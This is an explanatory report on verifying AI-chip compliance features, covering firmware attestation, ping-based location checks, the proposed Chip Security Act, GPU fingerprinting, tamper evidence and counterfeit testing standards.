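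In January 2026, the Open Compute Project added SOLID, a set of security requirements for reviewing devices. SOLID requires a device's root of trust to measure the device's firmware and make the measurements available for attestation, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes a review service from the test-equipment company Keysight. The firmware must also prevent a return to older versions, and the root of trust must resist certain physical attacks. But SOLID is meant as design guidance, and if a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether the device is still secure.

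Open designs would make a verifier's work easier, because the verifier could read the code, calculate the expected measurements and find out what the boot ROM should contain. Two open-source root-of-trust projects are Caliptra, which chip designers can build into their own products, and OpenTitan. NCC Group says it reviewed Caliptra's boot ROM and firmware under SAFE in 2023. The verifier would still have to check that the finished chip contains the published design and uses it.

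Progress on putting such designs into accelerators is harder to see. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that well-tested open designs for secure boot still had to be developed and put into leading AI chips. Caliptra is the preferred root of trust in SOLID's platform requirements, but those requirements apply to accelerators only if they are standalone devices, so they don't oblige every accelerator maker to adopt it.

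### Physical attacks and the vendors' response

Researchers with physical access to servers have undermined attestation on current Intel and AMD processors and on the Nvidia GPUs that depend on them (SecurityWeek, 2025). Intel's and AMD's protections were still vulnerable to physical attack in September 2026 (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

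AMD said it did not plan to mitigate the 2025 attack because its product was not meant to stop physical attacks, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel likewise said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks remained outside the scope of its protections. Gu and colleagues also exclude attacks that involve opening a GPU's package from the threats they consider, because advanced packaging makes such attacks difficult and likely to damage the chip.

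These limits may be reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's physical security, but a compliance feature also has to resist tampering by the chip's owner. A verifier that relies on attestation would have to secure the server by other means or wait for chips with that protection. Some vendors sell stronger protection for other uses. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips for security-critical systems, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. Versal is a separate product line from AMD's data-centre GPUs.

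### Keeping the firmware in place between checks

A compliance feature has to keep working after the inspector leaves. Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that approved firmware stays on a chip between checks.

A firmware update could permanently remove the option to turn off secure boot. This might work on existing chips, but when other vendors have tried it, researchers have found vulnerabilities that defeated the lock.

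Another is a hardware counter that goes up by one every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. Nobody could turn it back, so an inspector who found it unchanged would know that the chip had run only approved firmware since the last reading. The counter has to be large enough not to run out and return to zero. On a chip that runs at two billion cycles per second, a 32-bit counter would run out in about two seconds, while a 64-bit counter would last almost 300 years. Existing accelerators would need new hardware for this.

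The verifier could also send challenges at random times and require an answer before the owner has time to restore the approved firmware. If an owner used other firmware 10% of the time, thirty random checks would have about a 96% chance of catching it at least once. However, Baker and colleagues note that this may not work in a data centre that is cut off from outside networks for security.

The chip's memory could also provide evidence that the chip has run continuously since it started. The verifier would send the chip an encrypted password at start-up, and the firmware would keep it only in memory that loses its contents without power. If the chip could return the password months later, it would probably have been running the whole time. The firmware could also log the time since start-up. Both methods assume that the firmware was sound when the chip started.

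Baker and colleagues also suggest having approved firmware issue a signed certificate for each job, recording how much computing the job used. The chip could store a count of its certificates so that the owner could not delete one unnoticed. The verifier could then compare the total computing recorded with the chips' capacity. A thousand GPUs running for 30 days provide 720,000 GPU-hours. If the certificates accounted for only 650,000, the owner would have to explain the other 70,000. A licence could also limit a chip's functions if the verifier did not confirm receipt of its certificates in time.

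Electricity meters outside the chips could show whether the chips had been running continuously. Unlike the other methods, metering does not depend on a chip's firmware or security hardware, but a steady power supply alone would not show which firmware was running.

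## Can inspection confirm that location verification works?

An inspector examining a chip already knows where it is. Location verification is for other times, when the chip is running in a distant data centre and a regulator wants evidence that nobody has moved it.

The leading method is ping-based location verification, which some researchers call delay-based. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge containing a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. An inspector can help confirm that the system works, but can examine only the parts inside the chip.

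### How timing limits distance

No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that comes back quickly can't have come from far away. The limit is:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance between the server and whatever replied, v is the signal's speed, and t is the round-trip time. We divide by two because t covers travel in both directions.

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, and the responder is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. In a vacuum light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the limit is 1,500 kilometres. Most long-distance internet traffic goes through fibre, but radio signals in air travel at nearly the vacuum speed. A verifier who wants a limit that holds for any network therefore has to use 1,500 kilometres.

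Delay can make a chip look farther away but not nearer. The signal may take an indirect route or wait in a queue, the chip needs time to sign, and the owner could hold the reply back. Each extra millisecond in the round trip raises the upper limit on the chip's distance by 100 kilometres, at the speed of light in fibre. The owner cannot make the signal travel faster than light, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance.

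For example, the Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal from a server in Singapore would take at least 13 milliseconds to reach Hainan and return. If a chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is therefore not in Hainan. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away by fibre, a range that includes both Singapore and southern China. The chip may have moved, or the connection may just be slow.

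A slow reply is a reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that deliberate delays would probably give a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, which could itself alert a regulator. A slow reply also can't show that a chip is outside a forbidden country, because a chip close to a server there could still answer it slowly. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a 2026 paper on checking rented GPUs, concludes that enforcement needs honest servers near the chip.

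Several servers can locate a chip better than one. Each server's measured delay defines a circle around it, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. This guarantee holds only if the verifier treats every delay as an upper limit on distance. O'Gara and colleagues describe software that instead converts the delays into estimated distances and looks for the most likely location. Such an estimate can be more precise, but added delay can shift it away from the chip's true location.

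### How precise the method is in practice

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued for ping-based checks in an early proposal. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates their precision at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the technique and the network. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the best-case precision at about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify a country but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

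Tests on rented GPUs show that the precision of location verification depends heavily on having a server nearby. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a test that timed connections between a machine said to be in Sofia and 30 reference points. At best, the timings placed the machine within 3,168 kilometres of a reference point. The test ruled out nine false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik, which is more than 3,500 kilometres from Sofia.

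The researchers then used a public network of measurement devices to time a server containing an Nvidia B200, a recent data-centre GPU. Of the 169 devices that got a response, they discarded one because its time was physically impossible for its registered position. Measurements from the other 168 placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which alone placed the server within 79 kilometres of that device. The result for an older V100, which had no device so close, was within 270 kilometres.

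These are good results for a public network not built for this purpose. But the devices timed a response from the server's network connection rather than a reply signed by the GPU. The tests therefore show how well timing can locate a machine on the internet, but not which chip it contains.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration that added a signature, using the H100's ability to prove its identity cryptographically. The servers came from Google Cloud Run, an ordinary commercial service, so a regulator might not have to build its own network. Transformer gives no accuracy figures and describes no attempt to cheat the system. The demonstration is evidence that existing chips can take part in the exchange, which is much easier than resisting an owner who wants to deceive the verifier.

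A dedicated network would not cost much by industry standards. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. IAPS expected that setting up a software-only scheme to help enforce export controls and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Showing that chips are outside a few restricted countries takes fewer servers than locating them anywhere in the world.

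### Which parts an inspector can examine

A ping-based check relies on the device key, the firmware that responds, the network path and the trusted servers. Only the key and the firmware are in or beside the chip.

| Part | What has to be true | What an inspector of the chip can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | No copy exists outside the chip | How the chip stores the key, but not whether someone has a copy |
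| Responding firmware | It signs only for its own chip | The files in flash memory, and the chip's own attestation |
| Network path | Signals travel no faster than the formula assumes | Nothing |
| Trusted servers | Their recorded positions are right and nobody has tampered with them | Nothing |

The key is the weakest point, because timing shows only that something holding the key is near the server. The method is hard to fool if the real chip stays in place and its key stays secret. Forwarding the challenge to a chip in another country does not help, since the trip there and back adds delay. But if someone has copied the key, a decoy near the server can sign the reply while the chip is somewhere else, and the server would correctly record a valid signature and a short round trip.

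Opinions differ on how likely this is. James Petrie, who designed the off-switch and licence schemes for accelerators, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's public documents place the secret key on the die itself, where it is very small and would be difficult to remove, requiring highly specialised tools. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, reply that an owner with physical access and advanced tools might still extract the key. Both can be right, since a state has far more resources than a smuggler with a few hundred GPUs.

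Inspecting a chip can't confirm that location verification works, because it can't rule out a copy of the chip's key in a computer elsewhere, perhaps made before the chip left the factory. An inspector who takes the chip apart may learn how it stores the key and whether anyone has visibly damaged the surrounding circuits. Reading out the key to check it would also create the kind of copy that the system has to rule out.

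The verifier therefore needs other evidence to tie the key to the chip. This can come from a visit to the data centre or from a registry of each chip's identity, buyer and approved location, which IAPS recommends combining with the pings. Tee and Happel suggest replacing the key with a fingerprint based on small manufacturing differences between GPUs.

The inspector can check the firmware by reading the flash memory and requesting an attestation, with the same limits as for any other compliance feature.

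The verifier has to test the network and the servers separately from the chip, because they can cause errors that have nothing to do with the GPU. If a device's registered position is wrong, its circle is centered on the wrong place, as the impossible reading in the B200 test shows. The researchers could spot the mistake by comparing the device with 168 others, but a regulator with only one server in a region would have nothing to compare it with.

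### How pings compare with other ways to locate a chip

*Tracking AI Chips*, a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen that CSET published in October 2026, is the broadest comparison of methods. Feldgoise explained its findings in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The report covers five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning such as GPS, inferring a location from the networks a chip connects to, and pings.

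Of the location verification methods compared, only physical inspections and ping-based checks were judged verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The rest fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

Earlier work helps explain these results. According to IAPS, GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, but someone can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment. The signals also often fail to reach chips inside a data centre. O'Gara and colleagues note that some newer satellite services authenticate their signals, which may give more protection. Methods based on nearby networks can be accurate to within 50 to 500 metres in good conditions, but IAPS says they depend on insecure infrastructure and usually need an extra antenna. Pings are much less precise than either, but harder to fake.

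Avellar and IAPS researcher Grunewald (2026) reached similar conclusions about most of these methods in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which rates ten ways of checking exports that could be in use within about a year. Their ratings for the closest equivalents appear here beside CSET's findings.

| Method | CSET: meets all four criteria | Avellar and Grunewald: effectiveness |
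|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes | High |
| Ping-based checks | Yes | High |
| Sending chips in for inspection | No | High |
| Video inspection | No | Medium |
| Inventory management tools | No | Not rated |
| GPS and nearby networks | No | Not rated |

CSET disagrees with Avellar and Grunewald about having owners send chips in. Avellar and Grunewald propose choosing chips at random and demanding their return at short notice, which may be stricter than the mail-in inspections CSET considered. They also worry that an owner could stage the scene in a video inspection or use AI to fake the feed.

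Physically inspecting chips to check their location is much simpler than taking a chip apart. In the version that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the owner first supplies a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks. Inspectors visit, check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and compare the totals with those reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. BIS's records are imperfect for this purpose because they count everything shipped to a customer, not what is on site today.

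Inspectors can be deceived even on site. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with false labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that was already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone present, confirm that the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering.

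This case also shows how pings and visits can compensate for each other's gaps. A replica that doesn't work can't sign a challenge, so pings would have exposed the missing chips unless someone also had their keys. A decoy that answers pings from a nearby computer would be harder to explain to an inspector at the racks. Visits can also cover chips that haven't been switched on yet. Avellar and Grunewald note that pings reveal little about such chips while they are in transit or in a warehouse.

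CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies choose any method that meets all four criteria. In simulations, CSET found pings more cost-effective than visits, but it sees visits as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. It also says that pings have serious limitations. One, which Voltgrid News reports from CSET's work, is that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A company in China can rent computing time, legally or illegally, on a GPU that never leaves Malaysia, and the pings would show nothing suspicious.

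### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, was optional at first. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reports that Nvidia stressed at launch that the tool contained no kill switch. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that the finished service became generally available in May 2026 at no charge, and that it also monitors a fleet's health and checks its integrity.

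Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, links Nvidia's decision to require the tool for neoclouds outside the United States to chief executive Jensen Huang's appearance before Congress. Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board.

According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect, which GPU generations it covers or what will happen to companies that refuse. Nvidia has also not said what share of its installed chips the tool covers.

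The tool also relies on attestation, which Nvidia supports for this purpose only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, according to Voltgrid News. Researchers have demonstrated ping-based checks on the H100, which can also sign attestations, but those demonstrations do not show that Nvidia's service can verify the many H100s already in use.

Fleet Intelligence gives the location data to the cloud company, which then presents it to BIS in an audit. The company being audited therefore runs the software that produces the evidence. Signatures make that evidence harder to forge, but a chip that has left the fleet may be missing from the results. An inspector could compare the tool's list with the sales records and the hardware in the racks. Nvidia says it will continue its own checks at customer sites after delivery.

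### What the Chip Security Act would accept

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced a version six days later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

As of 5 December 2026, the Act is not yet law but has a good chance of becoming law soon. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it was one of three chip-security bills lawmakers were considering adding to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The plan to add three export-control measures dates from the summer, and Beijing denounced it as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026).

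*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve the plan, and that the text of the defence bill could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the final wording of this one could still differ from earlier drafts.

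The most recent public draft of the Chip Security Act came from the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip exported to or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification, as far as practicable, of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, using techniques feasible on the day the Act becomes law.

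The draft defines such a mechanism as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America lists the options as facility inspections, company declarations and ping-based signals, and calls pings the toughest. Rehman adds that the Commerce Department would decide which to require, and that any one would be enough.

The Act could therefore allow less verification than CSET recommends. A company's declaration that its chips are in the right place is weaker evidence than a visit or a signed, timed reply. The Commerce Department's choices will largely determine whether the law leads to real verification.

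Rehman, who isn't writing as a lawyer, also criticises the bill for calling on-site audits "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move things beforehand, so Rehman argues that visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The bill's wording allows surprise visits but doesn't require them.

Supporters see the flexibility as a strength. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says on-site audits would protect data centres that operate offline, where pings can't reach the chips. The group's *The Chip Security Act* also quotes a clause saying that the law does not require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Under this draft, a chip that failed a location check would keep working, and the authorities would have to find it.

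### The dispute over whether it can be done

Supporters of the Act argue that most of the technology already exists. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor and former physicist who has designed chips, said much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that independent experts agreed. The Act's supporters differ politically. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the Act a practical solution and ping-based checks one of the most promising ways to carry it out.

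Advocates of location verification consider it urgent mainly because of the scale of chip smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Such figures are very uncertain because they are extrapolated from the cases that investigators have found. AI Frontiers reports an earlier estimate of 100,000 for 2024 alone, with a range from tens of thousands to a million.

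The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the bill. In a July 2025 letter, it and other industry groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before any legislation, Transformer reported. In March 2026, the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America.

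Nvidia has been more positive in private, according to Foster, who said company representatives told him they could implement the Act's location requirements, MIT Technology Review reported on 12 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as saying "They never put anything in writing", but that when the technical safeguards came up their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's requests for comment, so the only source for the claim is Foster, one of the bill's sponsors.

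By May 2025, Nvidia had acknowledged that it could develop a system to send limited data about a chip's location, according to AI Frontiers. It has since released one and made it compulsory for some customers. Software-based location checks therefore appear feasible on recent chips. It is still fair to call them untested, because there are no published trials in which a determined owner tried to defeat a ping-based system on accelerators.

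Estimates of the time needed differ because people have different systems in mind. The original bill allowed 180 days, and some critics replied that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. According to Transformer, IAPS thought location verification could take as little as six months because a firmware update would be enough. Scher and Thiergart expected ping-based tracking to take two to four years. A year is probably enough to roll out software on chips that can already sign a reply, but it is not enough to design, manufacture and install chips that protect their keys better.

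Other objections would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might run cloud services for a US company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale. The growth of Fleet Intelligence weakens that claim, though it covers only about 100,000 GPUs, a small part of the total. The point about context is stronger, and CSET makes a similar one about remote rental.

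Foreign customers might also distrust chips that report to an American company or government. Critics compare the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US proposal for encryption hardware with a built-in way for the authorities to listen in. Chinese officials have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Transformer notes that buyers could turn to Huawei. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that a ping reveals neither what a customer is doing with the chip nor exactly where it is. This is true of the exchange itself, but a wary customer would also need to know what else the firmware does, which is as hard for the customer to establish as it is for an inspector.

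According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to go further than the present bill by introducing legislation in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

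## How can one tell that a chip is genuine and has not been tampered with?

Location checks, attestations and usage licences only work if the chip that responds is the registered one. An inspector therefore has to establish that the chip is genuine and that it has not been tampered with. A chip is genuine if the named designer and foundry made it and it still carries the identity they gave it. It is untampered if nobody has altered it since. A chip may meet only one of these conditions. For example, an owner can alter a genuine GPU, or a dealer can sell an old, unaltered GPU under a newer model's label.

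### Markings and serial numbers

The printed markings on a package or board are the easiest evidence to check, but also the easiest to fake. Counterfeiters replace old markings with new ones often enough that SAE International, which writes engineering standards for the aerospace and vehicle industries, set out tests for remarked and resurfaced parts in *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2017). One sign of remarking is a ghost marking, a trace of the old print under the new.

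A matching serial number shows only that someone put the right number on the part. The replica servers in the alleged Super Micro smuggling scheme also carried serial-number stickers. Finding the same serial number on two GPUs is more informative, because at least one of the labels must be false.

### Keys inside the chip

A device key is harder to fake than a label. An inspector can check the key the same way as an attestation, by following the certificates behind the GPU's signature back to Nvidia. Nvidia supplies those certificates through a public online service.

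According to IETF's *Network Device Attestation Workflow* (2019), a draft standard for network equipment, such a certificate contains a statement by the manufacturer that establishes the device's origin as it left the factory. The certificate can't show what happened to the device afterwards.

Its value also depends on the key staying secret. Nvidia designed its protections to withstand basic physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the GPU's data connections to read the traffic. But *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states, partly because the chips do not appear to have been tested extremely rigorously. Someone with physical access and laboratory equipment may therefore be able to extract a key.

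If the GPU is on the inspector's bench with no outside connection, a valid signature shows that this device holds the key. The inspector still can't be sure that Nvidia made the key for this device.

### Secrets from manufacturing differences

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that derives a secret from process variation, the small unintended differences that arise in manufacturing. One common type uses ordinary memory cells, each with two halves that are meant to be identical. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and tiny differences between its halves usually push it to the same value every time. The pattern across thousands of cells differs from chip to chip, and the manufacturer does not choose it.

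A few cells settle differently from one start to the next, so the chip has to correct errors. Suppose five cells settle as 1 0 1 1 0 at the first start. The chip takes the first cell as its secret bit and stores a note that the second and fifth cells differ from it. At a later start, the third cell settles as 0 instead of 1, and the chip reads 1 0 0 1 0. It uses the note to flip the second and fifth cells and gets 1 1 0 1 1. The majority is 1, so the secret bit is still 1. The note does not reveal the bit, because cells that started as 0 1 0 0 1 would produce the same note.

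If each cell goes wrong one time in twenty, a majority vote of five cells gives the wrong bit about once in 860 starts. A 128-bit key built this way would be wrong about one time in seven, so real designs need stronger error correction.

The secret from this kind of PUF is not stored anywhere while the chip is off, so it is harder to read by taking the chip apart than a value stored in fuses. But the chip must reconstruct the secret to use it, so attacks on a running chip remain possible. A PUF identifies a chip but does not show that its circuits are sound, since a chip with a hardware Trojan would have an equally distinctive pattern. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a fused key for Nvidia's GPUs and do not mention a PUF.

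### Fingerprinting 24 GPUs

Software can also measure manufacturing differences in chips that have no dedicated PUF circuit. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed that a website could distinguish devices with identical hardware and software by running short graphics programs and timing the GPU's execution units, which do its calculations. A later version by Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2026) adds a way to detect spoofing, where one device poses as another. That work is about identifying people's devices on the web.

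Tee and Happel tried a related idea on data-centre GPUs. They rented 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud provider and ran a program that made the processing units on each GPU race to increase a shared counter. Each unit recorded the number it read, which showed when it arrived. The finishing order varied between GPUs, and the results of many rounds formed a fingerprint.

A fixed fingerprint would be easy to record and replay. Tee and Happel therefore start the program with a number called a seed, which determines which threads race and how long each one waits. A different seed gives a different fingerprint on the same GPU, as they confirmed with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds. Before sale, someone would run the program on each GPU with many seeds and store the fingerprints. A verifier could later pick one of those seeds that had not yet been used in a check, run the program again, and compare the new fingerprint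 with the stored one.

In the main test, the researchers ran two seeds ten times on each GPU, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They treated eight of every ten runs as the factory record and the other two as later checks. They identified each GPU by finding the stored fingerprint with the smallest total difference from the new one. This picked the right GPU 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. When they used the better match from two runs, accuracy was 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%.

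This is a promising result for a method that needs no new hardware. But every GPU in the test was already on the register, so the program only had to choose the most similar of 24. An inspector also needs to recognise a GPU that isn't on the register, and the test gave no error rate for that. A larger fleet would contain more chips that resemble one another, and Tee and Happel expect that keeping the accuracy high would require more fingerprints per GPU.

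The researchers have also not shown that fingerprints survive ageing, transport, restarts or changes in temperature. These effects are hard to predict because the researchers developed the program by trial and error, without understanding in detail what inside the GPU causes the differences. If a fingerprint changed after three years of heavy use, an honest owner's GPU would look like a substitute.

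Nobody has yet tried to cheat the fingerprinting method, which is secure only if no one can simulate a GPU well enough to produce its fingerprint. For location checks, the program also has to take a predictable time. Finishing a 2.9-second run 1% early would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide about 2,900 kilometres in optical fibre. This timing problem doesn't arise when the inspector has the GPU in hand, so fingerprints might be useful for inspections before they are ready for remote checks.

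### Seals, enclosures and cameras

Checking a chip's identity does not show whether someone has opened it. Tamper evidence is meant to show this by leaving a visible trace of interference, whereas tamper resistance makes interference difficult. Seals, special packaging and video surveillance can all provide evidence of tampering, but Scher and Thiergart point out that they do not prevent it, so a regulator also has to act on what they reveal.

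The US standard FIPS 140-3 grades both kinds of protection for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold and use keys. Level 1 requires only ordinary production-quality components. Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as a seal or a coating that shows damage. Level 3 requires the module to be hard to open and to erase its secrets if someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires the module to detect penetration from any direction and to withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures.

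Nvidia's H100 is validated at Level 2, which does not require it to respond to physical tampering. A certificate also covers only the module the vendor has defined, which may be a small part of the product. The specialised devices that banks use to protect cryptographic keys are already sold at higher levels, but they do much less computing than an accelerator, which must shed hundreds of watts of heat through any enclosure around it.

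One proposal would put the accelerator and a separate security processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure that would permanently disable the chip if anyone broke in. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years for development and another year to produce the enclosures and fit them to existing chips. Fitting them requires temporary access to every chip, and each side would have to confirm that the other had not built a backdoor into the enclosure. Baker and colleagues listed both tamper-proof server enclosures and better tamper-proofing on the chip among the things engineers still had to design.

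Data centres already use cameras, but Scher and Thiergart expect that international inspectors would want to install their own and point them at the chips. These cameras would show whether anyone removed, added or modified hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, likewise suggests on-site inspectors or tamper-proof cameras to protect chips that monitor their own use. But cameras cannot show what happened before they were installed, and their footage is reliable only if the people who control it are trustworthy.

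| Protection | Status for AI accelerators |
|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | Available, but no inspection scheme uses them across a fleet |
| Level 2 cryptographic module | Validated for the H100 |
| Enclosure that disables the chip when someone opens it | Proposed |
| Stronger tamper-proofing on the chip | Proposed |

Without a seal, an inspector has to look for damage caused by opening the package. Someone who has milled or dissolved a package open has to make it look original again, and may leave scratches, mismatched glue, disturbed solder or a die of the wrong thickness. An inspector could look for these signs and compare the package with an unopened one from the same batch. X-ray images can show some damage under the surface. Signs of work on the outside do not prove tampering, because technicians also replace coolers and repair boards for ordinary reasons. No public trial seems to have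 measured how often inspectors recognise an accelerator package that an expert has opened and closed again.

### Testing for counterfeits

Electronics buyers have long had to deal with fakes, and many defence and aerospace companies test for them under the AS6171 standard. It applies when a buyer has decided to use parts without a known chain of custody back to the original maker, or has other reasons to suspect the parts (SAE International, *AS6171 Test Methods Standard*, 2016).

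Azarian (2022), the chair of the committee responsible for *SAE AS6171*, explains the standard's procedure. The buyer first scores the part's risk by how likely it is to be counterfeit and how much harm its failure could cause. The score falls into one of five levels, from very low to critical, and higher levels require more testing. An accredited laboratory then checks for some of the 69 listed defects, such as broken bond wires, incorrect materials and abnormal electrical readings.

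The sample test plan for complex chips at moderate risk has ten tests. The laboratory examines the outside of every part in the batch, then tests a sample more closely. The closer tests include X-ray imaging, analysis of the metals, an electrical test and opening some packages to look inside. The target is 65% confidence of detection.

The standard measures coverage as an average across the defects relevant to that type of part, so 65% is not the share of counterfeits the plan will catch. A crude fake usually has several defects. If it had three, and the laboratory had an independent 65% chance of noticing each, the laboratory would miss all three about 4% of the time. But a carefully altered genuine chip might have none of the defects on the list.

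The standard's main weakness for checking compliance features is its limited treatment of tampered parts, which someone has deliberately altered to do something secret or to behave differently from what the buyer expects. Its categories of counterfeit include recycled, remarked, overproduced, defective and cloned parts, as well as parts with forged documents. It also recognises tampered parts, but Azarian says that the release current in 2022 did not cover them. The related *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016) also excludes tampered parts from its measure of how well a test plan works.

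Azarian's committee was working on the gap. One planned method, netlist assurance, searches a circuit that a laboratory has recovered from a chip for hidden or unexpected behaviour. The committee had also proposed ten categories of defect for tampered parts, including unexpected firmware, changes to the die and unusual emissions. CALCE (2026), the University of Maryland research centre where Azarian works, says the field was moving beyond simple clones towards tampering and hardware Trojans in 2024 and 2025. Azarian also called for unbiased data on how well the tests detect counterfeits of different quality, which suggests that even the ordinary detection figures need more evidence.

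### Signed lists of components

A platform certificate is a signed list of a computer's parts, tied to a key in that computer. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) tested the idea for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and reported it in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*. The check works in three steps:

1. The manufacturer records the machine's serial number, components and firmware, signs the list and links it to a security chip in the machine.
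2. The buyer checks the signature and compares the list with the parts that the machine now reports.
3. The buyer repeats the comparison while the machine is in use, to detect swapped components or changed firmware.

The project used laptops and servers from companies including Dell, HP and Intel, and hard drives from Seagate. Some of the software was still at the proof-of-concept stage, and the products tested did not include an AI accelerator. The project also excluded anything a customer can't verify electronically. A customer could therefore use a platform certificate to detect that someone had replaced a server's GPU, but not that someone had altered a circuit inside the original one.

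The comparison assumes the manufacturer compiled its list honestly. Customers can also create their own list, which could help a verifier that distrusts the manufacturer. Inspectors could examine a server thoroughly once, sign a record of what they found and use it as the baseline for later visits.

Diamond and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary company that hurriedly buys replacement servers from a reseller it has used before. The new servers are 25% slower than the old ones and send traffic to unfamiliar addresses abroad. An investigation finds counterfeit components and malicious software. The company estimates that stricter requirements for information on origin would reduce the impact by 20%, and that changing supplier would reduce it by 80%. These numbers are invented, but they reflect the sensible view that better records can't fully make up for an unreliable supplier.

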